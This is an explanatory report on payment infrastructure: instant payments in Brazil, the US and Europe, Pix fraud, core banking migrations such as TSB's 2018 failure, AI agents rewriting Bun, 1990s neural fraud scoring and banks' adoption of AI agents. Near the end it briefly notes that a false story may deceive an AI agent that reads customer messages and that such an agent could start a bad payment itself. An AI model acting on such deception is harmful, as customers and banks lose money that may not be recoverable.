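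Americans already had cards they could use nearly everywhere, digital wallets such as Venmo, and Zelle. Zelle runs through banks and updates both customers' balances at once, even when the banks settle later. Wang and Phan consider these existing options the main reason for the low use of FedNow and RTP. Customers who already see money arrive immediately gain nothing from faster settlement between banks, so banks have little reason to pay for it.

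The large number of American banks slows membership in instant payment systems, but it has less effect on how many customers those systems reach, because customers are concentrated at the big banks. Ziadeh (2026), of the Kansas City Fed, found that 20.7% of the nearly 8,500 institutions with less than $10 billion in assets had joined FedNow by July 2026, with small credit unions furthest behind at 13.6%. RTP has fewer than 1,300 members but reaches about 70% of American accounts, and seven of the ten largest banks are on FedNow. If Congress adopted Brazil's 500,000-account rule, it would apply to relatively few institutions but cover a large share of customers.

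### What the studies can separate

In *Central banks, the monetary system and public payment infrastructures*, Duarte, Frost and colleagues (2022) attributed Pix's success mainly to compulsory participation for large banks and to the central bank's role in both providing the system and setting its rules. Two thirds of Brazilian adults had signed up in little over a year. Duarte works for that central bank, however. Pix's features were also introduced together, so Brazil's experience alone cannot show how Pix would have done if it had been free but optional, or compulsory but awkward to use.

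Frost and colleagues tried to separate the causes by comparing monthly payments per head in 13 countries and territories between 2001 and 2023. They controlled for fixed differences between countries and for events that affected everyone in a given year. These were the increases in payments per head associated with each feature:

- letting firms other than banks take part: 3.5%
- each additional use, such as paying bills: 2%
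- each link to another country's system: 2%
- public ownership: 1.8%

FedNow admits only banks and credit unions, which the first result suggests is a disadvantage. But the effects are small compared with the gap between Brazil and the United States. Even if public ownership added 1.8% every month, payments would only about double in three years, while Brazilians make more than 200 times as many instant payments per head as Americans do. The method also gives weak evidence about ownership, because ownership rarely changes within a country. Frost and colleagues lacked the data to test compulsory participation, and their sample does not include the United States.

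Countries can evidently reach heavy use of instant payments without forcing banks to join. Participation is voluntary in India, Thailand and Sweden, yet Wang and Phan report 11, 35 and 13 payments per person per month, respectively, in 2023. Sweden also weakens the simplest explanation for low American use, which is that Americans already had cards. Swedes had cards too, and their instant payment service belongs to private banks. Good existing services may slow the adoption of a new one without stopping it.

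Part of the gap between the United States and Brazil comes from the definition of instant payments. Wang and Phan count only RTP and FedNow for the United States, which gives 0.12 payments per person a month. They leave out Zelle because its banks may settle later, but they include India's main system, which also settles later. Their figure for Brazil, 27 a month, looks too high, since the central bank's totals work out to about 16 a month for 2023 and 31 for 2025. Neither adding Zelle nor lowering the Brazilian figure would come close to closing the gap.

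The best evidence for intervention is that the industry did not produce an open system during the four years Brazil's central bank encouraged one. This supports central bank leadership, and compulsory participation probably made the network useful sooner, but the evidence cannot show how much each contributed.

### Europe tries both

The European Union began with an optional scheme and then made it compulsory. Banks could offer instant euro transfers under common rules from November 2017. At the beginning of 2022, only about 11% of euro credit transfers were instant, according to the European Commission.

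A regulation adopted in 2024 required banks in the euro area to receive instant payments from 9 January 2025 and to send them from 9 October 2025. Banks may not charge more for an instant transfer than for an ordinary one, and they must check that the payee's name matches the account number before the customer confirms the payment. Because the duty to receive came first, every bank that started sending in October could reach customers throughout the euro area. The duty to send addressed a problem FedNow still has, which is that some banks receive instant payments but do not send them.

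The regulation lets customers keep using ordinary transfers. Keeping the old option available held back Europe's common direct debits, which most companies adopted only when the old schemes were about to close. Instant transfers should do better, because they offer something useful at no extra charge. Still, an employer that sends its payroll the night before payday gains little from a payment that takes ten seconds. The first full year with both duties in force is 2026, so it is too early to tell from annual totals how much the law has raised volumes.

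### Fraud on Pix

Users report 6 to 7 frauds for every 100,000 Pix payments, according to Duarte and Almeida. That is a low rate, but at 80 billion payments a year it means roughly 5 million frauds, or about one for every 30 of Pix's 148 million users. The true number must be higher, since some victims never report the fraud.

In 97% of fraud cases, the victim willingly sends the money after believing a false story. Fake shops, products and services account for 45% of the frauds and Ponzi schemes for 15%. Fraudsters find most of their victims through messaging apps and social networks. One-time codes like those from chip cards do not help when the real customer approves the payment. Europe's name check would not stop a fake shop whose account is in the shop's own name.

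Speed makes these frauds harder to undo. With an overnight transfer, a victim who has second thoughts in the evening may still reach the bank in time to stop it. A Pix payment arrives in seconds, and the fraudster can immediately move it to another account.

The central bank added most of its defences in 2021 and 2022, when people were already using Pix heavily. It limited the size of payments, let institutions hold suspicious ones, and created a mechanism for returning money to victims. Individuals can now send no more than 1,000 reais (about $185) between 8 p.m. and 6 a.m., unless they schedule the payment in advance. The cap also limits how much a robber can force someone to send at night. The central bank was still working on a new version of the refund mechanism in March 2026 (Banco Central do Brasil, 2026). It is also developing an AI system that scores payments for risk.

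Criminals have attacked institutions as well as customers. In recent incidents they exploited weaknesses at companies that connect payment providers to the central bank's network, and in smaller cases they infiltrated providers' technology staff. They moved the stolen money into cryptocurrency and illegal foreign exchange, partly through Pix. The central bank responded by limiting the size of payments from institutions that use these connection companies and setting stricter technical requirements for the companies. Both measures reduce some of the speed and openness that had helped small institutions join.

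Banks also have to keep money ready at all hours. Pix does not allow a provider's settlement account to go below zero, and banks can top it up from their main central bank accounts only between 6:30 a.m. and 6:30 p.m. on business days. A bank that underestimates its customers' spending on a Saturday may have to borrow from another participant, or its customers' payments will fail.

Fraud does not seem to have put Brazilians off Pix. In a survey that Galipolo presented in August 2026, 80% of people trusted Pix, compared with 76% for the Catholic Church and 70% for their own spouse. American banks that only receive instant payments avoid the risk that a fraudster will trick a customer into sending one, but their customers cannot send instant payments from their accounts.

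## Replacing a bank's core system, and what AI coding tools change

Instant payments run around the clock, but at many banks the core banking system, the software that keeps customers' balances, still updates accounts in a batch each night. This makes it hard to show customers a balance in real time, according to McKinsey's *Core banking in the age of AI*. In *Core Banking Systems and Options for Modernization*, Alcazar, Baird and colleagues (2024) expect that many American banks will have to modernise this software to take full advantage of instant payments.

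Replacing a core system happens within a single bank, but it is still slow. Alcazar and colleagues report that a full replacement can take several years and cost millions to hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Why banks keep old systems

Some American core systems are up to 40 years old. In a survey of 200 UK banks, 16% still used software from the 1960s and nearly 40% ran code from the 1970s, according to TechRound's *Are UK Banks Software Codes Outdated*. Some of that code may be outside the core system.

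The parts of an old core system depend on one another, and decades of patches have added more dependencies. The rule for an overdraft fee, for example, may sit in several programs that different people wrote in different decades. McKinsey reports that adding a new kind of deposit account can take months for this reason.

Bolton (2026), in *Navigating Legacy Technology in Community Banking*, explains that small banks put off upgrades because they are expensive at the start even if they save money later, the bank may lack the staff to manage them, and managers fear an outage or lost data. A bank that waits usually loses a little each year, but a replacement that goes wrong can cut off all its customers at once. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's *Market Structure of Core Banking Services Providers*, most American banks also rely on outside companies for their core systems,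 so their progress depends on how responsive those companies are.

Banks can spend less than a full replacement would cost by wrapping the old system in newer software that connects it to services such as FedNow, or by replacing one component at a time. Zions, a regional American bank with $90 billion in assets, replaced its lending system before its deposit system because the lending system is less visible to customers. Alcazar and colleagues report that the bank then ran thousands of simulations on the new deposit system, kept the old one running alongside it, and moved branches over one at a time.

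### The steps of a replacement

The steps below mostly follow the *Final Notice* (2022) to the British bank TSB from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' safety and soundness.

1. Map the data. Staff find where the old system keeps each piece of information and decide where it belongs in the new one.
2. Clean the data. They remove duplicates and records that the bank no longer needs.
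3. Rewrite the rules. Programmers make the new system calculate interest, charge fees and enforce limits.
4. Convert the data. They write programs that extract the data, change its format and load it into the new system, and try them on small batches.
5. Run both systems in parallel. The bank feeds the same transactions to each and reconciles the balances, which means tracing every difference to its cause.
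6. Move the customers. After rehearsals, the bank transfers the live accounts, either all at once or in groups.

Reconciling balances can take a long time because a difference isn't always an error. Suppose an old system works out the interest on a savings account each month and drops any fraction of a penny. An account with £1,000 at 2% earns £1.66 a month, or £19.92 a year. A new system that calculates the interest once a year pays £20. Across 5 million such accounts, the eight pence difference comes to £400,000 a year. Somebody has to find the cause, check what the bank promised its customers and decide which system is right.

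### TSB's weekend in April 2018

TSB separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept running on Lloyds's computers under a contract that could last ten years. When the Spanish bank Sabadell bid for TSB in March 2015, it expected to save about £160 million a year on technology by moving TSB to Sabadell's platform, Proteo. Sabadell had already moved seven banks it had bought onto Proteo. TSB had about 5.2 million customers and needed a new British version of the platform, running in new data centres.

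TSB committed staff and money to the project in December 2015 and aimed to move its customers on 5 November 2017. Its managers had planned backwards from that date. When the project fell behind, they conceded that the date had been "deliberately ambitious" and "based on very little information". On 29 September 2017 TSB announced that it would move customers in the first quarter of 2018, almost a month before its board approved a new plan. It moved them on 22 April 2018, about 28 months after the commitment and five and a half months late. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, nobody had even built a new banking platform in the UK in under three years before.

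TSB had called its date a "forcing mechanism" to keep suppliers working quickly. Swift's deadline for new-format messages also made banks hurry, but a bank that missed it could pay Swift to convert its messages. TSB had no fallback once it had moved.

TSB moved some services early, including its mobile app and cash machines, but left most of its data for a single weekend. If savings accounts had moved before current accounts, customers could not have seen all their accounts in one place. TSB also worried that moving in stages would be expensive, and difficult between platforms run by different companies, and it believed that Lloyds opposed the idea. The drawbacks were that one fault could affect every customer and that Lloyds's platform would remain available for only a very short time afterwards.

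TSB could also have left Lloyds by having a supplier run a copy of the Lloyds platform. In December 2015 the board recorded that it could not give up this option only to find the move to Proteo unworkable. On 10 April 2018 it approved the notice to Lloyds that gave the option up, a week before the last tests of the new platform finished.

Those tests put only one of TSB's two data centres under heavy use, although both were meant to serve customers at the same time so that one could carry on if the other failed. TSB had planned to test them together, but in the final weeks Sabis, the Sabadell subsidiary that built and ran the platform, proposed testing only one. TSB's technology staff agreed informally, kept no record of the decision and did not tell the board, because they saw it as a technical matter that carried no risk. The final test report, which arrived on the afternoon of 17 April,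 noted the omission for online and mobile banking, but the memo summarising the tests did not flag it. The next day the board considered a 972-page document that recommended going ahead.

The data arrived intact, and the underlying payment systems kept working. But the two data centres had configuration errors that showed up when they ran together, and many online and mobile sessions failed. Telephone banking and branch systems also had faults, and problems affected all 550 branches. Worried customers then produced more traffic than some of the services could handle.

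After TSB's 2018 migration, up to 1.9 million customers could not bank online, some for several weeks (BBC News, *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report*). The law firm Slaughter and May reviewed the failure for TSB's board and concluded that the system was "neither stable nor complete" and that Sabis was not ready to operate it (Credit Strategy, *TSB IT system not ready for 2018 migration, report finds*). TSB's chairman, Richard Meddings, replied that the review "doesn't paint the full picture".

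The failure cost TSB £330 million in compensation, fraud losses and other expenses (Lunn, 2019, *TSB board “lacked common sense” before IT meltdown*). That is about two years of the technology savings Sabadell had expected. Only about £32.7 million of TSB's costs were redress to customers (Technology's Legal Edge, 2023, *Managing migration and go live risk*).

In December 2022 the Financial Conduct Authority fined TSB £29.75 million (*Final Notice*, 2022) and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £18.9 million, a total of £48.65 million. According to the Bank of England, the total was £69.5 million before a 30% discount for settling. TSB's former chief information officer also had to pay £81,620 personally, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final notice from PRA to former TSB Bank plc CIO*.

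Computer Weekly quotes IBM's account of a more cautious replacement at another financial organisation. The project team ran several trial migrations, reversed each one and fixed the faults. It then opened the new system to its own members, staff, selected customers and new customers before moving existing customers. IBM sells this kind of work, so it has an interest in praising it, but moving customers in groups would have limited the damage at TSB, where the worst faults appeared only in real use.

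### Projects that never finish

TSB completed its move, but the Australian exchange ASX abandoned its first attempt to replace CHESS, the roughly 25-year-old system that settles share trades and records who owns the shares. The project began in 2016 and would have used a distributed ledger, the shared-record technology behind cryptocurrencies. ASX planned to switch in April 2021, then in April 2023, but it stopped the project in November 2022 after an outside review found the software only 63% complete, according to the Parliament of Australia's *The ASX CHESS Replacement Project*. It wrote off about A$250 million. A court later fined it A$20.5 million for announcing in February 2022 that the project was "progressing well", according to *ASX ordered to pay $20.5 million penalty for misleading conduct* (2026), a release from ASIC, Australia's markets regulator. ASX chose a ready-made product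 in November 2023, and the part that handles clearing went live 29 months later, in April 2026. Settlement should follow in 2029, according to InvestyWise's *Tata Consultancy Services Successfully Delivers CHESS Release 1 for ASX* (2026). Until then the old system has to keep working, and the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Assessment of ASX Clearing and Settlement Facilities* (2026) records that ASX had to strengthen its staffing and backup arrangements after an incident in December 2024. An average based on completed projects would include the 29 months but leave out the failed six-year attempt, making it look quicker and safer to replace such a system than it is.

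### What AI agents did for Bun

AI coding agents can now rewrite large programs quickly. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used them to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reports that translating the 535,496 lines took 11 days, with one engineer supervising about 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude at peak. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

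Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so the estimate of time saved comes from an interested party. The new version does work, though. In July, the software developer Simon Willison found it running inside Claude Code, Anthropic's widely used coding tool.

For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two more looked for mistakes and a fourth applied the corrections. None of the code worked at first, and the first full check produced about 16,000 errors. Agents worked through these, then the failing tests. The project relied heavily on Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks. These tests are written in a third language, so they could check the old and new versions in the same way.

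Even these tests missed some faults. Sumner counts 19 known ones, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a check contained code that the program needed to run. Zig always ran that code, but Rust left the whole check out of the version released to users, so the feature worked in the developers' version and broke in the released one.

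Sumner adopted the new code on 14 May but did not yet consider it ready for general release. Claude Code began using it on 17 June. By 19 July Bun had still released it only through its test channel, according to Willison (2026). The trial had by then lasted 66 days, six times as long as the rewrite.

### Which steps become faster

Bun's users had no balances to move, and anyone who disliked the new version could go back to the old one. A core banking system has neither advantage. The table goes back through the steps of a replacement, with a row for approvals and suppliers:

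| Step | What agents can speed up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping data | Reading old code and suggesting where each item belongs | Asking staff about items that nobody documented |
| Cleaning data | Finding duplicates and gaps | Getting missing facts from customers |
| Rewriting rules | Most of the writing and the first review | Deciding which old quirks to keep |
| Converting data | Writing and correcting the programs | Getting access to the old system, if another company runs it |
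| Running in parallel | Comparing balances and tracing differences | Watching both systems under real conditions |
| Approvals and suppliers | Preparing and checking documents | Decisions by boards, suppliers and supervisors |
| Moving customers | Preparing rehearsals | The rehearsals, the move and the weeks of watching afterwards |

Agents should help most with rewriting the core system's rules. An old core system is unlikely to have tests as thorough as Bun's, but a bank can use the old system as the test. It can replay last year's transactions through the old and new systems and have agents trace the differences. They could probably find the cause of the £19.92 in hours, but a person would still have to decide whether to pay the customer £20.

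Replaying old transactions also shortens the parallel run, because a bank can test twelve month-ends on the new system without waiting a year. But the bank can't rely on it to predict how customers will behave when something goes wrong, as TSB found when worried customers overloaded its services.

Outside companies are harder to speed up. TSB depended on Lloyds, Sabis and Sabis's many subcontractors. An American bank that rents its core system may not have the code to give to an agent, so its provider would have to rewrite it. Alcazar and colleagues write that some contracts leave it unclear who owns the customer data, and a bank can face a large bill for switching if the provider owns it.

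Agents could also help people make better decisions. TSB's plan required tests in both data centres, and according to the final test report, some tests had covered only one. An agent comparing the two documents could have found the gap within minutes on the evening before the board met. But TSB had given up its other option a week earlier, and to act on the finding, the directors would still have had to postpone a move they had announced.

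A rough calculation shows how much the other steps matter. Suppose a replacement takes 36 months, 14 of them spent writing and correcting code. If agents did that part 33 times as fast, the speedup implied by Sumner's estimate for Bun, it would take about two weeks, and the whole project would still take more than 22 months. If coding took 29 of the 36 months, the total would fall to about eight months. Coding's share will vary from bank to bank, and the steps overlap, so these figures only show the range of possible savings.

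Agents may affect how many banks start a replacement more than how long each one takes. Sumner says the realistic alternative for Bun was to keep fixing the old version forever. Two of Bolton's reasons for delay, the upfront cost and the shortage of technology staff, become weaker if one engineer can supervise work that once needed a team. Banks would still fear disruption. They could reduce the risk by using the time they save for more rehearsals and by moving customers in smaller groups, though managers who plan backwards from a date, as TSB's did, may choose an earlier date instead.

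## Neural networks in card fraud detection from the 1990s

In the early 1990s American banks began using neural networks, models that learn patterns from examples, to check card purchases for fraud. This is the closest earlier case of a learned model entering a live payment system. A bank could add the software to its card system without moving any customer's balance, and no regulator had set a deadline for adopting it. Within about nine years one product, HNC Software's Falcon, covered most of the world's card transactions.

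The statisticians Bolton and Hand distinguish preventing fraud from detecting it once prevention has failed. A chip card prevents copying, but only at shops with chip readers. A fraud model detects suspicious purchases, and the bank that issued the card can run it without help from shops.

### From a purchase to a score

Older systems used fixed rules. Mellon Bank's system flagged any account with more than four transactions in a day, according to American Banker's *Neural network proves potent ally in war against credit card fraud*. The rule did not adjust for holidays or for how often the customer normally used the card.

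A neural network learns its rule from past cases. HNC Software's *Form 10-K/A-1* (1998), an annual report to investors, describes a network as groups of equations, each with several weighted inputs and one output. In training, the software compares the network's output for each past transaction with what really happened, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. It may go through millions of records hundreds or thousands of times.

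Doug Reilly of Nestor, a rival of HNC, told American Banker that a traditional statistical model is like a neural network with one cell. An invented one-cell model shows how a score depends on the customer's past behaviour:

*z* = −8 + 0.5 × (price ÷ customer's usual purchase) + (number of purchases in the past hour)

Chance of fraud = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*z*))

Suppose somebody uses a card to buy a $500 television, the card's third purchase in an hour. If the cardholder usually spends $50 at a time, *z* is −8 + 5 + 3 = 0, and the chance of fraud is 50%. If the cardholder usually spends $400, *z* is about −4.4 and the chance is 1.2%. A real network has many more inputs and can learn combinations of them that one equation would miss.

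Falcon scored each purchase with two models, according to American Banker's *AT&T card unit signs with HNC to find fraud with Neural system*. One used fraud patterns from all of HNC's clients, and the other used the cardholder's own habits. The second model drew on purchases from recent months (Los Angeles Times, *Weapons Technology Aids in War Against Credit Card Fraud*, 1997).

### From a score to a decision

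The network produces only a number. Bank staff write the rules for acting on it, and they can change those rules without retraining the network.

The best rule depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose that approving a fraudulent purchase costs the bank the full price, that a phone call to the customer costs $10 and always settles the matter in time, and that refusing a genuine customer costs $50 in lost business. If the chance of fraud is *p*, approving a $500 purchase costs 500*p* on average, calling costs 10, and declining costs 50(1 − *p*). The bank should choose the cheapest:

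| Action | Chance of fraud, $500 purchase | Chance of fraud, $20 purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Below 2% | Below 50% |
| Hold the purchase and call | 2% to 80% | 50% to 80% |
| Decline | Above 80% | Above 80% |

The television purchase on the first customer's card has a 50% chance of being fraud, so it leads to a call, while the one on the second customer's card goes through. A real bank would step in at lower scores than these, because stopping a stolen card also prevents the thief's next purchases.

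Fraud is rare, which makes false alarms hard to avoid. Brause, Langsdorf and Hepp's *Neural Data Mining for Credit Card Fraud Detection* puts the rate at about one transaction in a thousand. At that rate, 100 of every 100,000 purchases would be fraudulent. A model that caught 80 of them and flagged just 1% of the genuine purchases would raise 999 false alarms, about 12 for every fraud it caught. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a fraud model, because a system that approved every purchase would be right 99.9% of the time and catch no fraud.

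Banks gave these models different amounts of authority. According to HNC's annual report, Falcon could detect a fraud in time for the bank to refuse the purchase. Canada Trust, by contrast, planned to run Falcon at the end of each day (American Banker, *Canada Trust Co. signs pact to use HNC system*). At Mellon, the model flagged accounts and investigators followed up.

### The Mellon Bank study

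In *Credit Card Fraud Detection with a Neural-Network*, Ghosh and Reilly (1994) describe how they built and tested Mellon's model. They trained it on a large sample of the bank's card transactions, each labelled as fraudulent or genuine. The frauds included the use of lost, stolen and counterfeit cards, cards intercepted before they reached the customer, and cards obtained with false applications, as well as mail-order fraud.

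They then tested the model on all account activity from a later two-month period, none of which they had used to train it. Using later data matched real use, where the model must detect new fraud after learning from past cases. Including all the activity kept fraud as rare as it is in practice, so the test gave a fair count of false alarms.

The network detected about ten times as many fraudulent accounts as the rule-based procedures, with about one twentieth as many false alarms. Mellon installed it on an IBM mainframe and used it on its card accounts.

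American Banker interviewed the bank's fraud prevention manager, Barbara Donovan-Lamb, seven months after the installation. Mellon then had 1.6 million card accounts:

| | Old rules | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged each day | Up to 1,000 transactions | About 400 accounts |
| Calls to customers each day | About 150 | About 120 |
| Frauds found | One a week | Four a day |
| Wait for an investigator while the account was blocked | 11 days | 2 days |

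Staff made about 1,050 calls for each fraud they found with the old rules, and 30 with the network. The number of flags fell by much less than the study's factor of 20, perhaps because the bank chose how many accounts to review. Scores let a bank do that, because its investigators can start with the highest scores and stop when they run out of time.

Mellon expected its fraud losses to fall by 40% in 1993. These results are impressive, but the old rules were very easy to beat, and Reilly was a vice president of Nestor, which sold the system. Mellon's own figures support the study's main finding, but they compare two different periods, so the difference may reflect a change in the amount of fraud.

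### How Falcon spread

HNC began in 1986 and spent several years looking for commercial uses of neural networks, some of which it had developed to find tanks hidden among boulders and trees. It introduced Falcon in September 1992, according to a press release that Strickland (1993) reposted as *Visa, HNC Inc. develop neural network as a weapon to fight fraud*.

| Date | Cards or accounts covered by Falcon |
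|---|---|
| Late 1993 | Nearly 25 million |
| About 1994 | More than 70 million |
| About 1995 | More than 140 million |
| May 1999 | More than 260 million |
| October 2001 | More than 400 million |
| 2012 | More than 2.5 billion |

The first three figures come from American Banker, the third from its brief *S. African Bank Picks HNC Anti-Fraud System*. The 1999 figure comes from the news story *EFalcon Preys on Credit Fraud* (1999), the 2001 figure from CU Times' *Major vendor now bids to throw neural net over money launderers* (2001), and the last from FICO's *Big Data Analytics’ First Success Story*. FICO is the later name of Fair, Isaac, the credit-scoring company that bought HNC in 2002.

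Visa alone had 309 million cards worldwide in 1993, so Falcon covered less than a tenth of the world's cards that year. By October 2001 it covered 65% of all card transactions, CU Times reported. After the merger, Fair, Isaac said Falcon covered 65% of the world's credit card transactions and 85% of those in the United States, according to Finextra's *Barclays renews Fair Isaac Falcon fraud contract*. In 2012, FICO said Falcon covered about two thirds of all payment cards.

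Most of these figures came from the vendor, HNC, which had an interest in large numbers. Its filings are a useful check because a company has to warn its investors of bad news. HNC's annual report for 1997 listed "increasing saturation of market demand" for Falcon as a risk and said that the company might have to rely more on sales abroad. The American market seems to have been filling up already, about five and a half years after the launch. By the end of 2000, HNC's customers included nine of the ten largest American card issuers, according to HNC Software's *Form 10-K* (2001), although some of them may have bought products other than Falcon.

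Falcon alone had not reached 90% of American credit card transactions by the time of Fair, Isaac's figure, but neural networks as a whole may well have, since Nestor and others sold them too. Europe's common credit transfers went from first use to more than 90% in six years, faster than Falcon, but with a legal deadline for the last part. Falcon spread quickly at first, reaching 24 American card issuers within roughly two years, while European companies mostly kept their old formats for the first two years of common credit transfers.

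It is harder to tell how much fraud the models prevented. HNC said Falcon reduced losses by 20% to 30% compared with other methods. Colonial National Bank reported that losses from counterfeit cards and cards lost in the post fell by up to 50%. The Nilson Report, an industry newsletter, forecast that American card fraud would cost at least $967 million in 1993, and the Los Angeles Times put annual losses at about $1.5 billion in 1997. The two estimates may cover different kinds of fraud, and card spending was growing, so the higher figure for 1997 doesn't show that the models failed.

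### Why banks did not need a deadline

Fraud scoring was a firm-level change. Customers kept the same cards and shops kept the same terminals, so a bank could install Falcon alone.

The network effect worked in the banks' favour, because each new client improved the shared model by giving HNC more transactions to train on. Unlike the first banks on a new message standard, early clients did not have to translate anything for banks that had not yet joined. A bank that uses Falcon must also contribute data to it, and the pool has grown to more than 9,000 banks, according to Machine Learning Times.

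The benefit was also easy to measure. A fraud model reduced a loss that banks already counted in dollars, and Mellon could see each day how many of the accounts it investigated were fraudulent. American Banker reported that the Falcon service cost between $250,000 and $2 million and typically paid for itself within a year. A bank could estimate the savings before buying by running a model on past transactions, as Ghosh and Reilly had done.

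Most mistakes were easy to correct. If the model stopped a genuine purchase, the customer could ring the bank to unblock the card. If it missed a fraud, the bank was no worse off than it would have been without the model. Reversing a mistake still took time, and Mellon's 11-day wait under its old rules shows how badly a bank could treat customers whose accounts it had wrongly blocked.

HNC also sold Falcon through companies that already processed card payments for many banks. The biggest, First Data, handled 56 million accounts and planned to put most of them on Falcon in 1994. That would add at least 28 million accounts, more than Falcon covered at the time. HNC Software's *HNC's Business as of December 31, 2000* lists three other processors, Electronic Data Systems, Total Systems and Equifax. They paid HNC monthly fees based on the number of transactions, and small banks could get fraud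 scores through them without running the software themselves.

Much of this happened before American supervisors published detailed expectations for how banks should check their models. Banks were still cautious. HNC told investors that buyers considered software affecting such important operations high-risk, and that a sale could take from 60 days to 18 months. Installation took 30 to 60 days according to American Banker in 1993, and two to six months according to HNC's annual report for 1997.

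In 2002 HNC's chief executive, John Mutch, gave a much longer figure, saying customers had told the company that it took two years to get the fraud software "up and running and optimized", according to a conference transcript filed by Fair, Isaac (2002). Mutch was promoting a new product meant to make installation easier, so he had a reason to stress the difficulty. But the figures could both be right if a bank could switch the software on within months and then spent much longer adjusting its rules and connecting its other systems.

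### How an agent differs from a scoring model

A Falcon system that refused purchases without asking anyone ranks as acting within set limits on the scale of authority levels. Banks therefore gave a learned model authority over live payments in the 1990s. That authority was narrow, because the model gave one number for each purchase and the bank's rules allowed only a few responses.

An agent investigating the same $500 television purchase might read the customer's messages, phone the shop, block the card, issue a refund or change the customer's contact details. If it could choose among ten actions at each of five steps, it would have 100,000 possible sequences. The bank could not write a rule for each sequence, and most would never come up in a test.

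Past data is also less useful for testing an agent. Ghosh and Reilly's two-month test used past purchases, which scoring could not change. A customer's reply to an agent depends on what the agent asked, so past records cannot show how a different conversation would have gone. Mellon could check a flagged account by asking the customer about the purchase, but whether an agent was right to refund someone may not have such a clear answer.

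Thieves could try to evade a scoring model by changing what they bought, and HNC had to update its models as fraud patterns changed. Thieves could not argue with a scoring model, but a false story may deceive an AI agent that reads messages or talks to customers, as it does most victims of fraud on Brazil's Pix.

A fraud model's worst mistakes are blocking a legitimate payment or missing a fraudulent one that someone else started, whereas an agent that can send money can start a bad payment itself. On Fedwire or Pix, the bank may not get that money back.

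These differences matter much less for an agent that only suggests which accounts an investigator should check first. Mellon's model did much the same job, and a bank could test such an agent the same way, by running it on two months of old cases and counting the frauds it found.

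## AI agents inside banks, 2023 to 2026

Banks began trying generative AI, which writes text and code on request, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By 2025 many were testing agents built on the same models. About half of financial firms now say they are adopting agents, but fewer than a quarter have taken them past a pilot. The agents that banks have described publicly mostly read documents, suggest answers or prepare changes for an employee to approve.

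Banks are adopting AI agents individually, as they did fraud scoring in the 1990s. There is no deadline, and nobody counts agent activity the way Swift counts messages. Surveys are the main record, and they are much less precise than Swift's counts.

### How many firms use agents

The most detailed figures come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). Between October 2025 and January 2026, the centre surveyed 203 fintechs (young technology-based finance companies) and 149 traditional institutions such as banks and insurers. Of these 352 firms, 52% were adopting agentic AI, with 29% running pilots and 23% at a later stage. The adoption rate was 57% among fintechs and 45% among traditional institutions.

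Other surveys found different adoption rates. MIT Technology Review Insights asked 250 banking executives in 2025 and found 52% piloting agents and 16% using them beyond pilots. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, defined agents broadly and found 62% of 340 institutions running them.

Pilots account for much of the disagreement. Including pilots, the Cambridge figure is 52% and the MIT figure is 68%. Excluding them, the figures are 23% and 16%, so the MIT survey has the higher total but the lower share of firms past the pilot stage. Most of the firms behind a headline that half or two thirds of banks "use agents" are only running pilots.

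Adoption figures also depend on what counts as an agent. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from the G20 countries and beyond, defines agentic AI as autonomous systems that can plan, reason and carry out complex goals independently, according to TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). A chatbot that looks up the bank's holiday policy would not meet that definition but could meet a looser one. Some Cambridge respondents probably used a looser definition. Respondents reported wider use of agentic AI than of supervised learning, the family of methods behind most credit scores and fraud models, and 53% of all the firms spent less than $100,000 a year on AI, which in many countries would not pay for one experienced engineer. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance suggests that newer AI is easier to adopt because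 providers sell it ready-made. If so, some firms may have just switched on an agent feature in software they already rented.

The sample also leans towards small firms. More than a third of respondents had fewer than 50 employees and only 14% had more than 5,000. The centre warns that firms interested in AI were more likely to reply. But the answers are nearly a year old, so the true share in late 2026 is probably higher than it was then.

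A November 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority comes closer than these percentages to showing supervisors what agents are allowed to do, because it counted individual uses of AI as well as firms. Of 118 firms, 75% used some kind of AI. About 55% of their uses involved some automated decisions, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Most of the uses relied on older kinds of model, so the survey is only a starting point for understanding agents.

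### What the agents may do

Banks' public descriptions allow a rough sorting by authority level:

| Authority level | Example inside a bank |
|---|---|
| Read data | Searching internal documents and summarising them |
| Propose an action | Suggesting an answer to an employee who is on the phone to a customer |
| Act after approval | Correcting faulty code once a manager agrees |
| Act within set limits | Refusing a card purchase that gets a high fraud score (a scoring model does this, with no agent involved) |
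| Act without limits | None among the banks described here |

Most activity is probably in the top rows of the table. The most common uses of AI in the Cambridge survey, counting pilots, were process automation (79% of firms), data visualisation and software engineering (75% each) and customer support (74%). Those figures cover every kind of AI. According to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), the OCC described national banks' approach to generative and agentic AI in spring 2026 as "measured". It said that human oversight was built into the work and that most uses were aimed at productivity and customer experience.

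The customer service tool that DBS, Singapore's largest bank, announced in July 2024 is an example of an assistant that may only make suggestions. It was built for the bank's 500 customer service officers in Singapore, who handle more than 250,000 queries a month. The tool transcribes calls live, searches the bank's internal guidance, suggests answers and drafts a summary after each call. The officer decides what to tell the customer. DBS forecast that calls would become up to 20% shorter. If an average call lasts ten minutes, that would save at most 8,300 hours a month, or about 17 hours per officer. A strict definition of an agent would exclude the tool, but a broad survey would probably count it.

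In June 2025, Leigh-Ann Russell, chief information officer of the American bank BNY, told the Wall Street Journal that the bank had dozens of "digital employees", each with its own login and a human manager. One type looks for weaknesses in the bank's software and writes corrections by itself, but its manager must approve each correction. The other type checks payment instructions. Each copy works for a single team, which limits the systems it can reach if something goes wrong.

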